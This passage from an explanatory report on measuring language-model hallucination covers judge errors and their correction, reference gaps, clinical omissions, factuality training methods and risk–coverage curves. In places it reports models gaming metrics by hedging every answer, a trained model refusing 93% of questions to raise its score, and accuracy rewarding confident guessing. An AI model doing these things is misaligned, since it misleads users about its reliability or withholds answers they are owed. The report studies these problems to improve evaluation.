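| "I don't know, but it could be 140°F" | not attempted | error, not hallucination |
| "Many people believe it is 140°F" | incorrect | hallucination |
| "I don't know" | not attempted | error, not hallucination |

A hedge warns the user to check, which is a good reason to treat a hedged mistake more leniently, but a user in a hurry may reheat the food to 140°F anyway. A model could also reduce its hallucination rate to zero by adding "I'm not sure" to every answer, including those it reliably gets right. AA-Omniscience discourages the most extreme version of this by giving no credit when a model claims not to know the answer, even if it then gives the right one. HalluScore's hallucination rate has no such safeguard.

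Alansari and Luqman had people label the answers of 17 models. Their rate is a share of all responses, so the nearest equivalent in AA-Omniscience is the wrong share, not the hallucination rate. These are some of the results for factual hallucinations:

| Model | Factual hallucinations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% |
| Grok 4 | 65.4% |
| o3 | 80.1% |
| Noon | 85.0% |

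GPT-5's 25% should therefore be compared with its wrong share of 49% in AA-Omniscience, not with the 81%. The remaining difference could come from the questions, the language, the model's settings or the lenient treatment of hedged answers. The results don't count hedged mistakes separately, so they don't show how much the leniency matters. A separate count would show whether a model with a low rate knows the answers or only sounds less sure of them.

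The instructions probably reduced the number of hedged mistakes. They told models to answer briefly and without additional details, and unlike those in AA-Omniscience, they didn't invite abstention. A model following them closely might leave out a doubt it would otherwise have expressed, and the mistake would then count as a hallucination instead of a hedged mistake.

The choice of questions also raises the rates. Alansari and Luqman tested the 17 models on 1,153 questions and kept only the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. They then wrote 500 more with similar traps. As with AA-Omniscience, the results are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they fabricate answers in ordinary use.

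Some trap questions make abstention harder to grade. One asks when the iPhone 9 came out, although Apple never released a phone with that name. Another asks in which year the singer Mohammed Abdu performed with Umm Kulthum, and the reference answer is "None", because they never performed together. A model that says so is giving the correct answer, not declining. A model that replies "I don't know" doesn't make anything up but fails to correct the user's mistake, and a test that counts only hallucinations would score both replies the same.

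Even a short answer can be right and still include a false or unsupported detail, which Alansari and Luqman recorded as a "partial hallucination". They published rates from 0.00 to 0.04 with a percentage sign, but 0.04% of 827 answers is less than one answer, so the figures are presumably proportions, with a highest rate of about 4%. Claude Opus 4, whose answers averaged 25 words, had a rate of 0.03, while o3, whose answers averaged 5 words, had 0.00. The main hallucination rate doesn't count these added details, so short answers gave o3 no advantage there, and o3 hallucinated on the main answer more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.

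## How mistakes by the judge change the error rate

People labelled the answers behind HalluScore's error rates, but a language model judged the answers for many of the other rates given so far. Such a judge misses some false statements and flags some true ones, so an error rate measured this way is an estimate. It can be far from the true rate even if the judge is usually right.

Two numbers describe the judge's mistakes. The *detection rate* is the share of false statements that it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of true statements that it flags. They determine what an evaluator will observe:

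observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose 5% of a model's statements are false, and the judge has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of 1,000 statements, 50 are false, and the judge flags 40 of them. It also flags about 48 of the 950 true ones. The observed rate is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 8.75%, and more than half of the flagged statements are true. With other true rates, the same judge would give these results:

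| True error rate | Observed error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.75% |
| 5% | 8.75% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% |

This judge overstates error rates below 20% and understates those above 20%, the rate at which its misses and false alarms cancel out. If a developer cut a model's true error rate from 5% to 1%, the observed rate would fall by only about a third. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern for accuracy. A judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones overstates a model's accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understates it when the true value is above 75%.

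### Correcting the rate

An evaluator who knows both of the judge's rates can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, (0.0875 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) gives the true rate of 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to language model failure rates, provided the judge does better than random guessing.

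Evaluators have to estimate the judge's detection rate and false-alarm rate from a sample that people have also labelled. When errors are rare, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate has a large effect. In the example, estimating that rate at 3% instead of 5% would give a corrected error rate of 7.5%, and estimating it at 7% would give 2.4%. A 10-point mistake in the detection rate would matter much less, giving 5.8% if the estimate were too low and 4.4% if it were too high. The false-alarm rate matters more because it applies to the 95% of statements that are true.

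Lee and colleagues provide a formula for the uncertainty in the corrected rate. If the judge labels 10,000 statements and people label a separate random sample of 200, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate is 1% to 9%. With 1,000 human labels, it is 3% to 7%. But those 1,000 labels alone would give a narrower interval of about 3.6% to 6.4%, so in this case the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. Whether the corrected rate is more precise than human labels alone depends on the true rate and on the judge's two rates.

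An alternative called PPI++ starts from the error rate in the human-labeled sample and uses the judge's labels to refine it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that it performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was poor.

Neither method can correct the error rate when the judge misses most errors and reports almost none. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, warns that a near-zero rate from such a judge is weak evidence about the true rate. If the judge flags one case in ten, the true rate could be 29% to 56%. This range is only illustrative because it assumes no false alarms and uses detection rates measured in a different way.

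### How often judges and people agree

The SAFE method checks statements with Google Search. In *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared its labels with those of FActScore's human annotators on 16,011 facts and found 72.0% agreement. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right four times as often as the annotators, so human labels can be wrong too. Some of the disagreements may have arisen because the annotators used Wikipedia while SAFE searched the web.

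The judge's rate of agreement with human labels doesn't show which mistakes it makes. If 5% of statements are false, a judge that approves every statement agrees with perfect human labels 95% of the time but detects none of the false statements. Its kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, would be 0.

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of automatic hallucination measure on four datasets, using responses from 37 language models. On the data with human labels, GPT-4 as a judge had the best average agreement score, 0.74, where random guessing would score about 0.5. UniEval, a measure of factual consistency, averaged 0.50. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, scored 0.83 on one set of conversations but 0.49 on another. The measures also correlated weakly with each other, so the choice of measure could change which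 model appeared to hallucinate less.

Some of the agreement between measures was misleading. On two sets of conversations, UniEval and another measure labelled every response a hallucination. Because hallucinations were common there, both were often right and seemed to agree with better measures. They would be useless on a model that rarely hallucinates.

A newer judge did much better on a narrower task. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests whether coding models invent things such as software packages. On 138 responses with human labels, its judge detected 93% of the hallucinations, and 89% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about 42 of 45 hallucinations and 5 of the other 93 responses, a false-alarm rate of about 5%. If only 5% of the responses had been hallucinations, fewer than half of its flags would have been correct. The researchers assigned the human labels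 without seeing the judge's, but then re-examined only the cases where the two disagreed, which could raise agreement but not lower it.

People can agree closely when they have clear rules and verified answers. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. For HalluScore, one of its two datasets, two annotators reached a kappa between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of the 17 models. For the other, HalluTruthQA, kappa was 0.92 on whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 on the hallucination's broad type and 0.80 on its detailed type.

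The rules matter because a judge that only compared dates could accept a hallucination. For example, one question asks in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and the model replies "In the year 1945". The year is right, but he graduated from the University of Damascus, so the dataset labels the reply a hallucination.

The competing systems were much less reliable than the annotators. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.77, both on new questions and on answers from models that the systems had not seen in training. The rules limited entrants to fairly small models without search tools, so these scores don't show what the best current judges can do. Validation results can also carry over badly to different data. The winner on new questions scored 0.94 on the development data, which mixed both datasets, but 0.77 on the test data,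 which contained only HalluScore's deliberately difficult questions.

### Absent from the reference or contradicted by it

A judge can also have a high false-alarm rate because its instructions define an error too broadly. Suppose the reference answer to the question about reheating leftovers is "165°F", and a model replies "165°F, which you can check with a food thermometer". The extra advice is sound, but a judge told to flag anything the reference doesn't support will count this reply as a hallucination.

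Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They took 300 questions from three public datasets and had three small models answer each one. A person labelled all 900 answers, consulting outside sources when the reference wasn't enough to check a claim. Answers could include additional true details, but a single false detail meant the whole answer was labelled a hallucination. A second person labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 271 of them (kappa 0.81).

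Seven language models then judged the same answers under different instructions. The *strict* instructions counted any claim that the reference didn't support as a hallucination. The *factual* instructions said that a claim missing from the reference doesn't necessarily contradict it, and that correct additions are acceptable. The following rates are calculated from the published error counts and combine the answers of all three models. Human labelers found a hallucination in 45% of the answers.

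| Judge | Instructions | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | strict | 99% | 76% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | factual | 88% | 15% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | strict | 89% | 17% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | factual | 86% | 11% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | strict | 73% | 43% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | factual | 35% | 5% | 19% |

The new instructions cut GPT-5.4's observed rate from 86% to 48%, even though the answers were the same. Claude Opus 4.7's rate changed much less, apparently because it already accepted true additions under the strict instructions. Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, stopped raising most of its false alarms but also missed nearly two thirds of the hallucinations.

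Claude Opus 4.7's reported rate of 44% under the factual instructions is almost exactly right, partly by luck, because its 54 false alarms and 58 misses nearly cancelled out. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would report about 15% when judging a model that hallucinated in only 5% of its answers.

Two further tests support the explanation that judges were penalising true additions. Removing the additional material from a set of answers cut the false-alarm rate under the strict instructions from 52.9% to 23.2%. Valjakka and colleagues also varied how detailed the instructions were separately from how they defined an error, and only the definition made a detectable difference for GPT-5 mini.

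Older automatic methods both flag acceptable answers and miss hallucinations. A model that tests whether the reference logically implies the answer flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the human annotator accepted. ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, missed almost half of the hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which used 200 question–answer pairs, also found that ROUGE missed many hallucinations.

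Even good judges had more trouble with longer answers. Under the factual instructions, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Each label covered a whole answer, so longer answers gave both the judge and the annotator more details to get wrong. Disagreement can be substantial even when judging individual sentences. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the best judge disagreed with a human annotator on whether a source supported a summary sentence in 10–14% of cases.

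### When the judge treats two systems differently

If a judge made mistakes at the same rates for every model, the measured differences between models would shrink but their order would stay the same. In practice, the judge may mark correct statements as errors more often when a model adds more detail or writes in an unfamiliar style.

Suppose two models each make false statements 5% of the time, and the judge detects 80% of them for each model. The judge also wrongly flags 5% of the first model's true statements and 8% of the second's. The observed error rates are then 8.75% and 11.6%, so the second model looks worse. If the evaluator measures the judge's mistakes only on the first model and applies the same correction to both, the rates become 5% and 8.8%. The correction increases the difference from 2.9 to 3.8 points, even though the models' true error rates are equal.

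Fiedler found such a reversal in real data. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from a difficult general test. On biology questions, the judge's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, where zero would mean that the judge couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models ranked the less accurate one higher, and the confidence interval made the wrong ranking look reliable. Evaluators need human labels for each model to check whether a shared correction is safe, and collecting them removes much of the saving from using a model as the judge.

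The same problem can affect experiments on teams of AI agents. A June 2026 preprint reported that the hallucination rate rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when each agent saw its teammates' full output, and concluded that errors were spreading from agent to agent. The current version, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), withdraws that conclusion.

Three agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A teammate might then write that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona. The teammate would be reporting the error without adopting it, but a judge told to flag anything incompatible with the facts would count the sentence as a hallucination. Agents that share output have more errors to report, so this kind of false alarm increases only in the condition with sharing.

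The preprint's runs didn't save the agents' outputs, so Rodrigues couldn't check whether this explained the original result. Instead, he re-scored 1,832 outputs from a later, unpublished version of the study, in which sharing had raised the rate from 0.289 to 0.554. Three language models from different companies labelled whether each output asserted a wrong fact itself or attributed it to another source. Sharing raised the rate by 0.20 when any mention of a wrong fact counted, but changed it by −0.02 (95% interval −0.046 to +0.004) when only assertions counted. Of 50 outputs from teammates who had seen the wrong destination, the judges found that 49 attributed it to someone else. The other output gave the right destination.

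This is good evidence that the earlier scoring exaggerated the effect, but it doesn't settle whether sharing spreads errors. The assertion result comes from only 10 trials with sharing, and people have not yet checked the labels. In a later set of 40 trials per condition, assertions fell by 0.05 when two judges had to agree but rose by 0.02 when one was enough. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agents, one judge found that assertions fell from 0.16 to 0.02 while all mentions, including reports, rose from 0.35 to 0.57. Counting every mention as an error would have penalised these agents for pointing out a teammate's mistake.

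### Gaps and mistakes in the reference

A perfect judge will still give a misleading rate if the evidence is incomplete. If the evidence supports no false statement but lacks some true ones, the effect is the same as a false alarm:

unsupported rate = share of false statements + share of true statements × share of those missing from the evidence

For the leftovers answer, where the reference list lacks a third of the true statements, the formula gives an unsupported rate of 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3, or 50%, the same as before. Missing evidence raises the rate more when errors are rare. If only 5% of a model's statements were false but the evidence lacked a fifth of the true ones, the unsupported rate would be 24%.

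Mistakes in the reference answers also inflate the error rate of an accurate model. In a short-answer test where 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that got everything right would have a measured error rate of 3%. A model that answered 5% of the questions wrong would have a measured error rate of about 8%, unless it repeated some of the reference's mistakes.

Checking the judge against people doesn't reveal these problems if the people use the same reference, because they may also label a true statement as unsupported. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) looks for wrong labels in hallucination datasets by asking two people to re-examine the cases where two language models and the original label conflict. This takes less work than relabelling everything, but it misses mistakes that the dataset and both models share. The reviewers also saw the models' reasons,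 and when the reviewers couldn't agree, the two models had two of the five votes.

### What to publish with an error rate

A careful report should state the evidence and the definition of an error, name the exact version of the judge, and publish the judge's instructions. Valjakka and colleagues' results show how much the version and instructions can matter. Agreement between people shows how clear the labelling rules are, and the judge's detection and false-alarm rates show how it may have distorted the result.

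The sample that humans label should resemble the statements that the judge will label. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a validation sample chosen for convenience can give the wrong correction if harder cases are more common outside it. A report that compares models should give the judge's error rates for each model.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, shows how to report most of this. Its judge, GPT-5.4, decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, rather than looking for errors. On 164 pairs with known labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar. The researchers corrected the observed rate and calculated an interval by repeatedly resampling the 82 papers and the judge's two rates.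 They acknowledged that the correction assumes the judge's rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

Resampling whole papers matters because pairs from the same paper are not independent. Statements from the same answer aren't independent either, so evaluators should resample whole answers. The intervals earlier in this section were calculated as if every statement were independent, so they are probably too narrow.

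For the judge in the first example, researchers could usefully report that it flagged 8.75% of 10,000 statements. They could add that, on 1,000 other statements that people had checked against named sources, it detected 80% of the false ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the true ones. The corrected error rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 7% if statements from the same answer are treated as independent.

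## Does reliability need a measure of its own?

Even an error rate that allows for the judge's mistakes covers only part of what people mean by a reliable model. A model that answers questions about leftovers might be reliable because little of its output is false, because it declines questions it can't answer correctly, or because it gives the right temperature every time someone asks. A model can have one of these strengths without the others, such as when it is right 95% of the time but gives its wrong answers with no sign of uncertainty.

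The meaning of reliability also depends on the model's job. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) uses the example of GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems, so its estimated reliability as a planner is 0.40. When GPT-4 checks plans instead of writing them, its reliability needs more than one number, because accepting an invalid plan and rejecting a valid one are different mistakes.

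### Right on every attempt

Google DeepMind released a test of whether models succeed repeatedly on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 easy prompts in families of four closely related ones. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. Under the strict score, family pass⁴, a model passes a family only if it solves all four prompts consistently over repeated attempts.

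The top five of the 18 models were right on 96–98% of single attempts. All five got 100% on a lenient score that allows for failed attempts, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict score. In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026), Rojas names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, with a strict score of 92.4%. A single bad answer can fail a whole family of questions, so this score doesn't mean Astra got 7.6% of the questions wrong. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

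The failures were probably concentrated in certain prompts rather than random. If the strict score takes four attempts at each of four prompts, a model that failed 3% of attempts at random would pass only about 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶), and the top five models did much better. Kelly and colleagues also chose starting prompts that at least one of five models had failed on, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so this isn't mainly a test of factual knowledge.

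Repeated attempts still show whether a model fails the same questions each time, which a single error rate can't. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly. One always fails the same 3 questions in 100, while the other has a 3% chance of failing any question. Over four attempts at 100 questions, the first model would get 97 right every time and the second about 89. The second is less consistent, but a user could catch many of its mistakes by asking again, whereas the first would keep repeating the same false answers. The strict score also requires a correct answer on every attempt, so it presumably penalizes declining as much as a wrong answer and therefore can't replace a count of false statements.

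### Omissions and false statements in clinical notes

The main argument for a separate error measure is that recall doesn't distinguish an omission from a false statement. The two leftovers answers, for example, both had a recall of 0.6. The distinction matters in practice if one fault does more harm than the other, or if a change to a system can reduce one without reducing the other. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on both points.

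The study comprised 18 experiments, in each of which GPT-4 wrote notes from the same 25 transcripts of medical consultations, and 50 doctors were recruited to check the notes. Two clinicians looked in the transcript for evidence for every sentence of a note, then for relevant transcript sentences that the note had left out. They graded an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

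| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors ÷ sentences checked | 0.65% | 0.58% |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, and a hallucination was over two and a half times as likely to be major as an omission. But the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, about 0.64 per note compared with 0.19. The last row of the table, calculated from the published counts, obscures this difference because the transcripts are much longer than the notes, so counts per note are easier to compare. The study therefore supports counting the two faults separately, but it does not support assuming that false statements are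 always the bigger danger.

Changes to the instructions affected hallucinations and omissions differently. In one series of experiments, revised instructions cut major omissions from 61 to 0 over 25 notes, while hallucinations only fell from 4 to 3. Another revision reduced omissions but slightly increased hallucinations, most of them minor. Both got worse when GPT-4 had to extract a list of facts before writing the note, with major hallucinations rising from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47.

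The two best versions show why a developer needs both counts. One produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and the other produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. Ranking by hallucinations alone would put the first version ahead, even though a difference of one hallucination in 25 notes means very little and the ten omissions could have affected patients' care.

The two rates can also move together. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, the hallucination rate fell from 33.6% for a model working alone to 20.6% for a system of several cooperating agents. The omission rate fell by a similar amount, from 38.5% to 24.5%. Either rate would have shown the improvement, but the researchers had to measure both to know that.

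### What five training methods changed

Developers also train models specifically to be more factual. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, applied five such methods to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the results with the original. They used VeriScore to check long answers against web search results. These are the averages for 490 biographies:

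| Method | Statements | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 35.1% | 47.2% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 33.8% | 43.6% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 15.4 | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 28.1% | 44.0% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 15.3 | 34.2% | 46.6% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 37.4% | 1.9% |

The unsupported column is the difference between the two columns before it. Precision is the average of each answer's precision, so dividing the average counts gives a different figure. Recall is measured against a target of 20 supported statements, not a list of reference facts.

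FAITH had the highest precision because its typical biography was three words long. Its recall was only 1.9%, so precision and recall together are enough to reject it. KnowRL made more unsupported statements than the original model and had lower precision and recall, so rejecting it doesn't require another measure either.

FLAME is harder to judge. Its biographies contained 17% fewer unsupported statements than the original model's, but its precision was no better because it also made fewer supported ones. Someone reading a whole biography would see about three fewer unsupported statements, but any one statement they quoted would be no less likely to be unsupported. The number of unsupported statements shows this difference, while precision and recall alone do not.

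The objection that an error rate only repeats precision is correct for the unsupported rate when that rate is 1 minus precision. It doesn't apply to the number of unsupported statements per answer, a contradiction rate, a separate count of refuted statements, or grades of severity like those in the clinical study.

An improvement can be large enough to show up on every measure. Amatya and colleagues tested the version of FactAlign released by its developers, which is based on Llama 3 8B. Compared with the model it was built on, unsupported statements fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer and supported statements rose from 30.5 to 32.4. The total number of statements hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come from writing less.

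VeriScore's counts of unsupported statements are less trustworthy than its counts of supported ones. Two of the researchers labelled 300 statements without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the statements that VeriScore had marked as supported but only 65% of those it had marked as unsupported. The researchers balanced the sample across verdicts, so these figures may not hold for a typical answer. Still, an evaluator who wants to publish a separate error count should check the statements marked as unsupported with particular care.

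### Different questions, different error rates

A second objection is that an error rate depends on how difficult the questions are. The original Llama model's precision was 35% on biographies but 62% on a set of general factual requests. The choice of evidence also mattered, since checking the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision to 14%.

Error rates depend on how hard the test is, which is a good reason to name the test when quoting one and not to compare rates from different tests. Accuracy also depends on the test. The original model answered 3.4% of questions correctly on SimpleQA and 41.6% on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Difficulty is therefore no more a reason to reject error rates than to reject accuracy. Giving all the models the same questions solves most of the problem for both measures.

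It doesn't solve all of it, because models choose which questions to answer. Amatya and colleagues gave each model 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and their published rates imply these counts:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34 | 154 | 812 | 82% |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 79% |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 91% |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 95% |

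FactGRPO gave 18 more right answers than the original model and 380 more wrong ones. Measured by accuracy alone, this is a small improvement. On TruthfulQA, the same method made the model more cautious. Wrong answers fell from 48% to 40% of all questions, but right answers fell further, from 42% to 23%. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would choose FactGRPO on the first test and the original model on TruthfulQA, while one who looked only at the share of wrong answers would choose the reverse.

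These results strongly support reporting errors, but they don't necessarily justify a new measure. If every reply is right, wrong or declined, accuracy and the abstention rate are enough to calculate the error rate. A report needs to include only two of these three rates, but many include just accuracy.

### Silence and the error rate

The third objection is that a model can get a perfect error rate by refusing every question. The released version of KnowRL, which builds on a different model from the one in the tables above, came close to doing this. Its developers reported that its SimpleQA score rose from 1.92% to 4.56%, and Amatya and colleagues found a similar rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%, on 500 questions. However, the score ignored refusals, which rose from 10% to 93% of replies in the 500-question test, while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

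Declining to answer had some value, since wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33. A model that is wrong 98% of the time when it answers should probably decline most questions. But users deserve to know that it now answers only 7% of them, and the score did not show this.

The objection therefore applies to any error rate published alone, but it is much weaker when the report also gives coverage, the share of questions that the model answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) pairs coverage with risk, another name for the error rate on attempts. A model that always declines has zero coverage, and it can't get a perfect score because its risk is undefined without any attempts to divide by. A model that answers one question out of 1,000 and gets it right has a risk of zero, but its coverage of 0.1% makes the result easy to dismiss.

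### The risk–coverage curve

Coverage and risk describe a system at one level of caution, which developers can often change. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers often trace the idea of a classifier that may abstain to Chow's work in 1970, and El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised the trade-off between risk and coverage in 2010. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a system's whole performance with a curve showing the risk at each level of coverage.

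Drawing the curve requires a confidence score for every answer. The evaluator sets a threshold, keeps the answers that score at or above it and treats the rest as abstentions. The resulting coverage and risk give one point on the curve. The evaluator then lowers the threshold to include more answers and get the next point, and repeats this until the system answers everything. If the confidence scores are useful, risk is low at first and rises as less certain answers are included.

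Suppose a food safety helpline tests two systems on 100 questions. Each system answers the questions it is most confident about and passes the rest to staff.

| Coverage | System A: wrong answers | System A: risk | System B: wrong answers | System B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 15.0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| 40% | 6 | 15.0% | 2 | 5.0% |
| 60% | 10 | 16.7% | 8 | 13.3% |
| 80% | 14 | 17.5% | 18 | 22.5% |
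| 100% | 18 | 18.0% | 32 | 32.0% |

System A answers more questions correctly than System B, but its confidence is a poor indicator of whether an answer is right. B is much better at identifying its weak answers. If the staff can handle 60 of the 100 questions, the helpline should choose B, which would give 2 wrong answers instead of 6. If they can handle only 20, A is better, with 14 wrong answers instead of 18.

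A single rate would hide this. Suppose A's developer publishes A's risk when it answers every question, which is 18%, while B's developer sets a high threshold and publishes a risk of 5%. B would look far more reliable, but it would make many more mistakes than A if the helpline needed an answer to every question. B's developer could also change the published figure from 5% to 32% just by lowering the threshold.

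The helpline can set a maximum risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes between these two approaches. With a maximum risk of 10%, the helpline would choose B, which could answer 40 questions, because A exceeds that risk at every coverage in the table. With a minimum coverage of 80%, it would choose A.

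Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is roughly the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Averaging the five rows gives 16.4% for A and 14.6% for B, so B scores better even though A is the better choice for a helpline with few staff. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the area along with the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. Those two risk figures are more useful to someone who needs most questions answered.

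Real systems differ greatly in how much they gain from declining to answer. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), the model Qwen had an error rate of 43.9% when it answered every English question, but only 9.8% when it answered just the fifth it was most confident about. The same restriction lowered the error rate of the model Jais only from 63.1% to 44.8%, so Qwen's lead grew from 19 to 35 percentage points.

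The way a system measures confidence can matter as much as the facts it has learned. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares a confidence score based on average word probabilities with one in which the model checks its own answer. For a version of Qwen on a set of science questions, the self-check raised the share of questions the model could answer at a 10% error rate from 0.9% to 46.3%. The benefit was much smaller on TruthfulQA, where another score based on probabilities worked better, so good results on one test don't guarantee good results on another.

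### Comparing systems at the same coverage

Many systems decline to answer in words and give no confidence score, so each test produces a single point instead of a curve. AA-Omniscience, for example, gives one point per model. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that comparing such systems by their accuracy on answered questions is unfair because it leaves out the lost coverage, and recommends comparing their risk at the same coverage.

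On SimpleQA, FLAME answered 149 questions with an error rate of 79%, while the original model answered 188 with an error rate of 82%. FLAME might be better at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones, or it might just require more confidence before answering. An evaluator could test this by removing the original model's 39 least confident answers. If at least 37 of them were wrong, the original model would have an error rate as low as FLAME's or lower on the same number of questions, without any extra training.

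Comparing two pairs of coverage and risk figures can sometimes show whether a system has improved or is only declining more questions. *MuninAI* (2026) tests software that adds tools and checks to a language model. On one set of questions, the software reduced coverage (the share of questions answered) from 84.4% to 62.8% and risk (the share of those answers that were wrong) from 51.8% to 10.4%. Correct answers therefore rose from about 41% to 56% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from about 44% to 7%. The software was more cautious, but caution alone can't explain the result, because declining more questions never produces extra correct answers.

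The low end of a curve needs careful reading because it is based on few answers. System B made no mistakes in its 20 most confident answers, but a system with a true error rate of 14% would do the same about one time in 20. Like factual precision, risk does not measure how serious each error is.

High coverage isn't always desirable, either. *MuninAI* includes questions about invented references and missing sources, for which the right response is to decline. Coverage on these questions fell almost to zero, as intended, leaving too few answers for a meaningful error rate. If they were combined with ordinary questions in one curve, correct refusals would count as lost coverage, so evaluators should report the two groups separately.

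## Single scores that combine accuracy and error

Public rankings usually give each model one score per test, most often accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this encourages models to make things up. Accuracy gives no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with even a small chance of being right improves the expected score, and maximizing accuracy means training the model never to decline to answer.

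Penalties for errors matter because models start out prone to guessing. They first learn to predict the next word in a large collection of text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training can teach it to decline to answer instead of guessing, but that often lowers its accuracy.

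Accuracy alone can be misleading, as two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the questions. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. o4-mini's original lead therefore came from guessing more often, not from greater knowledge.

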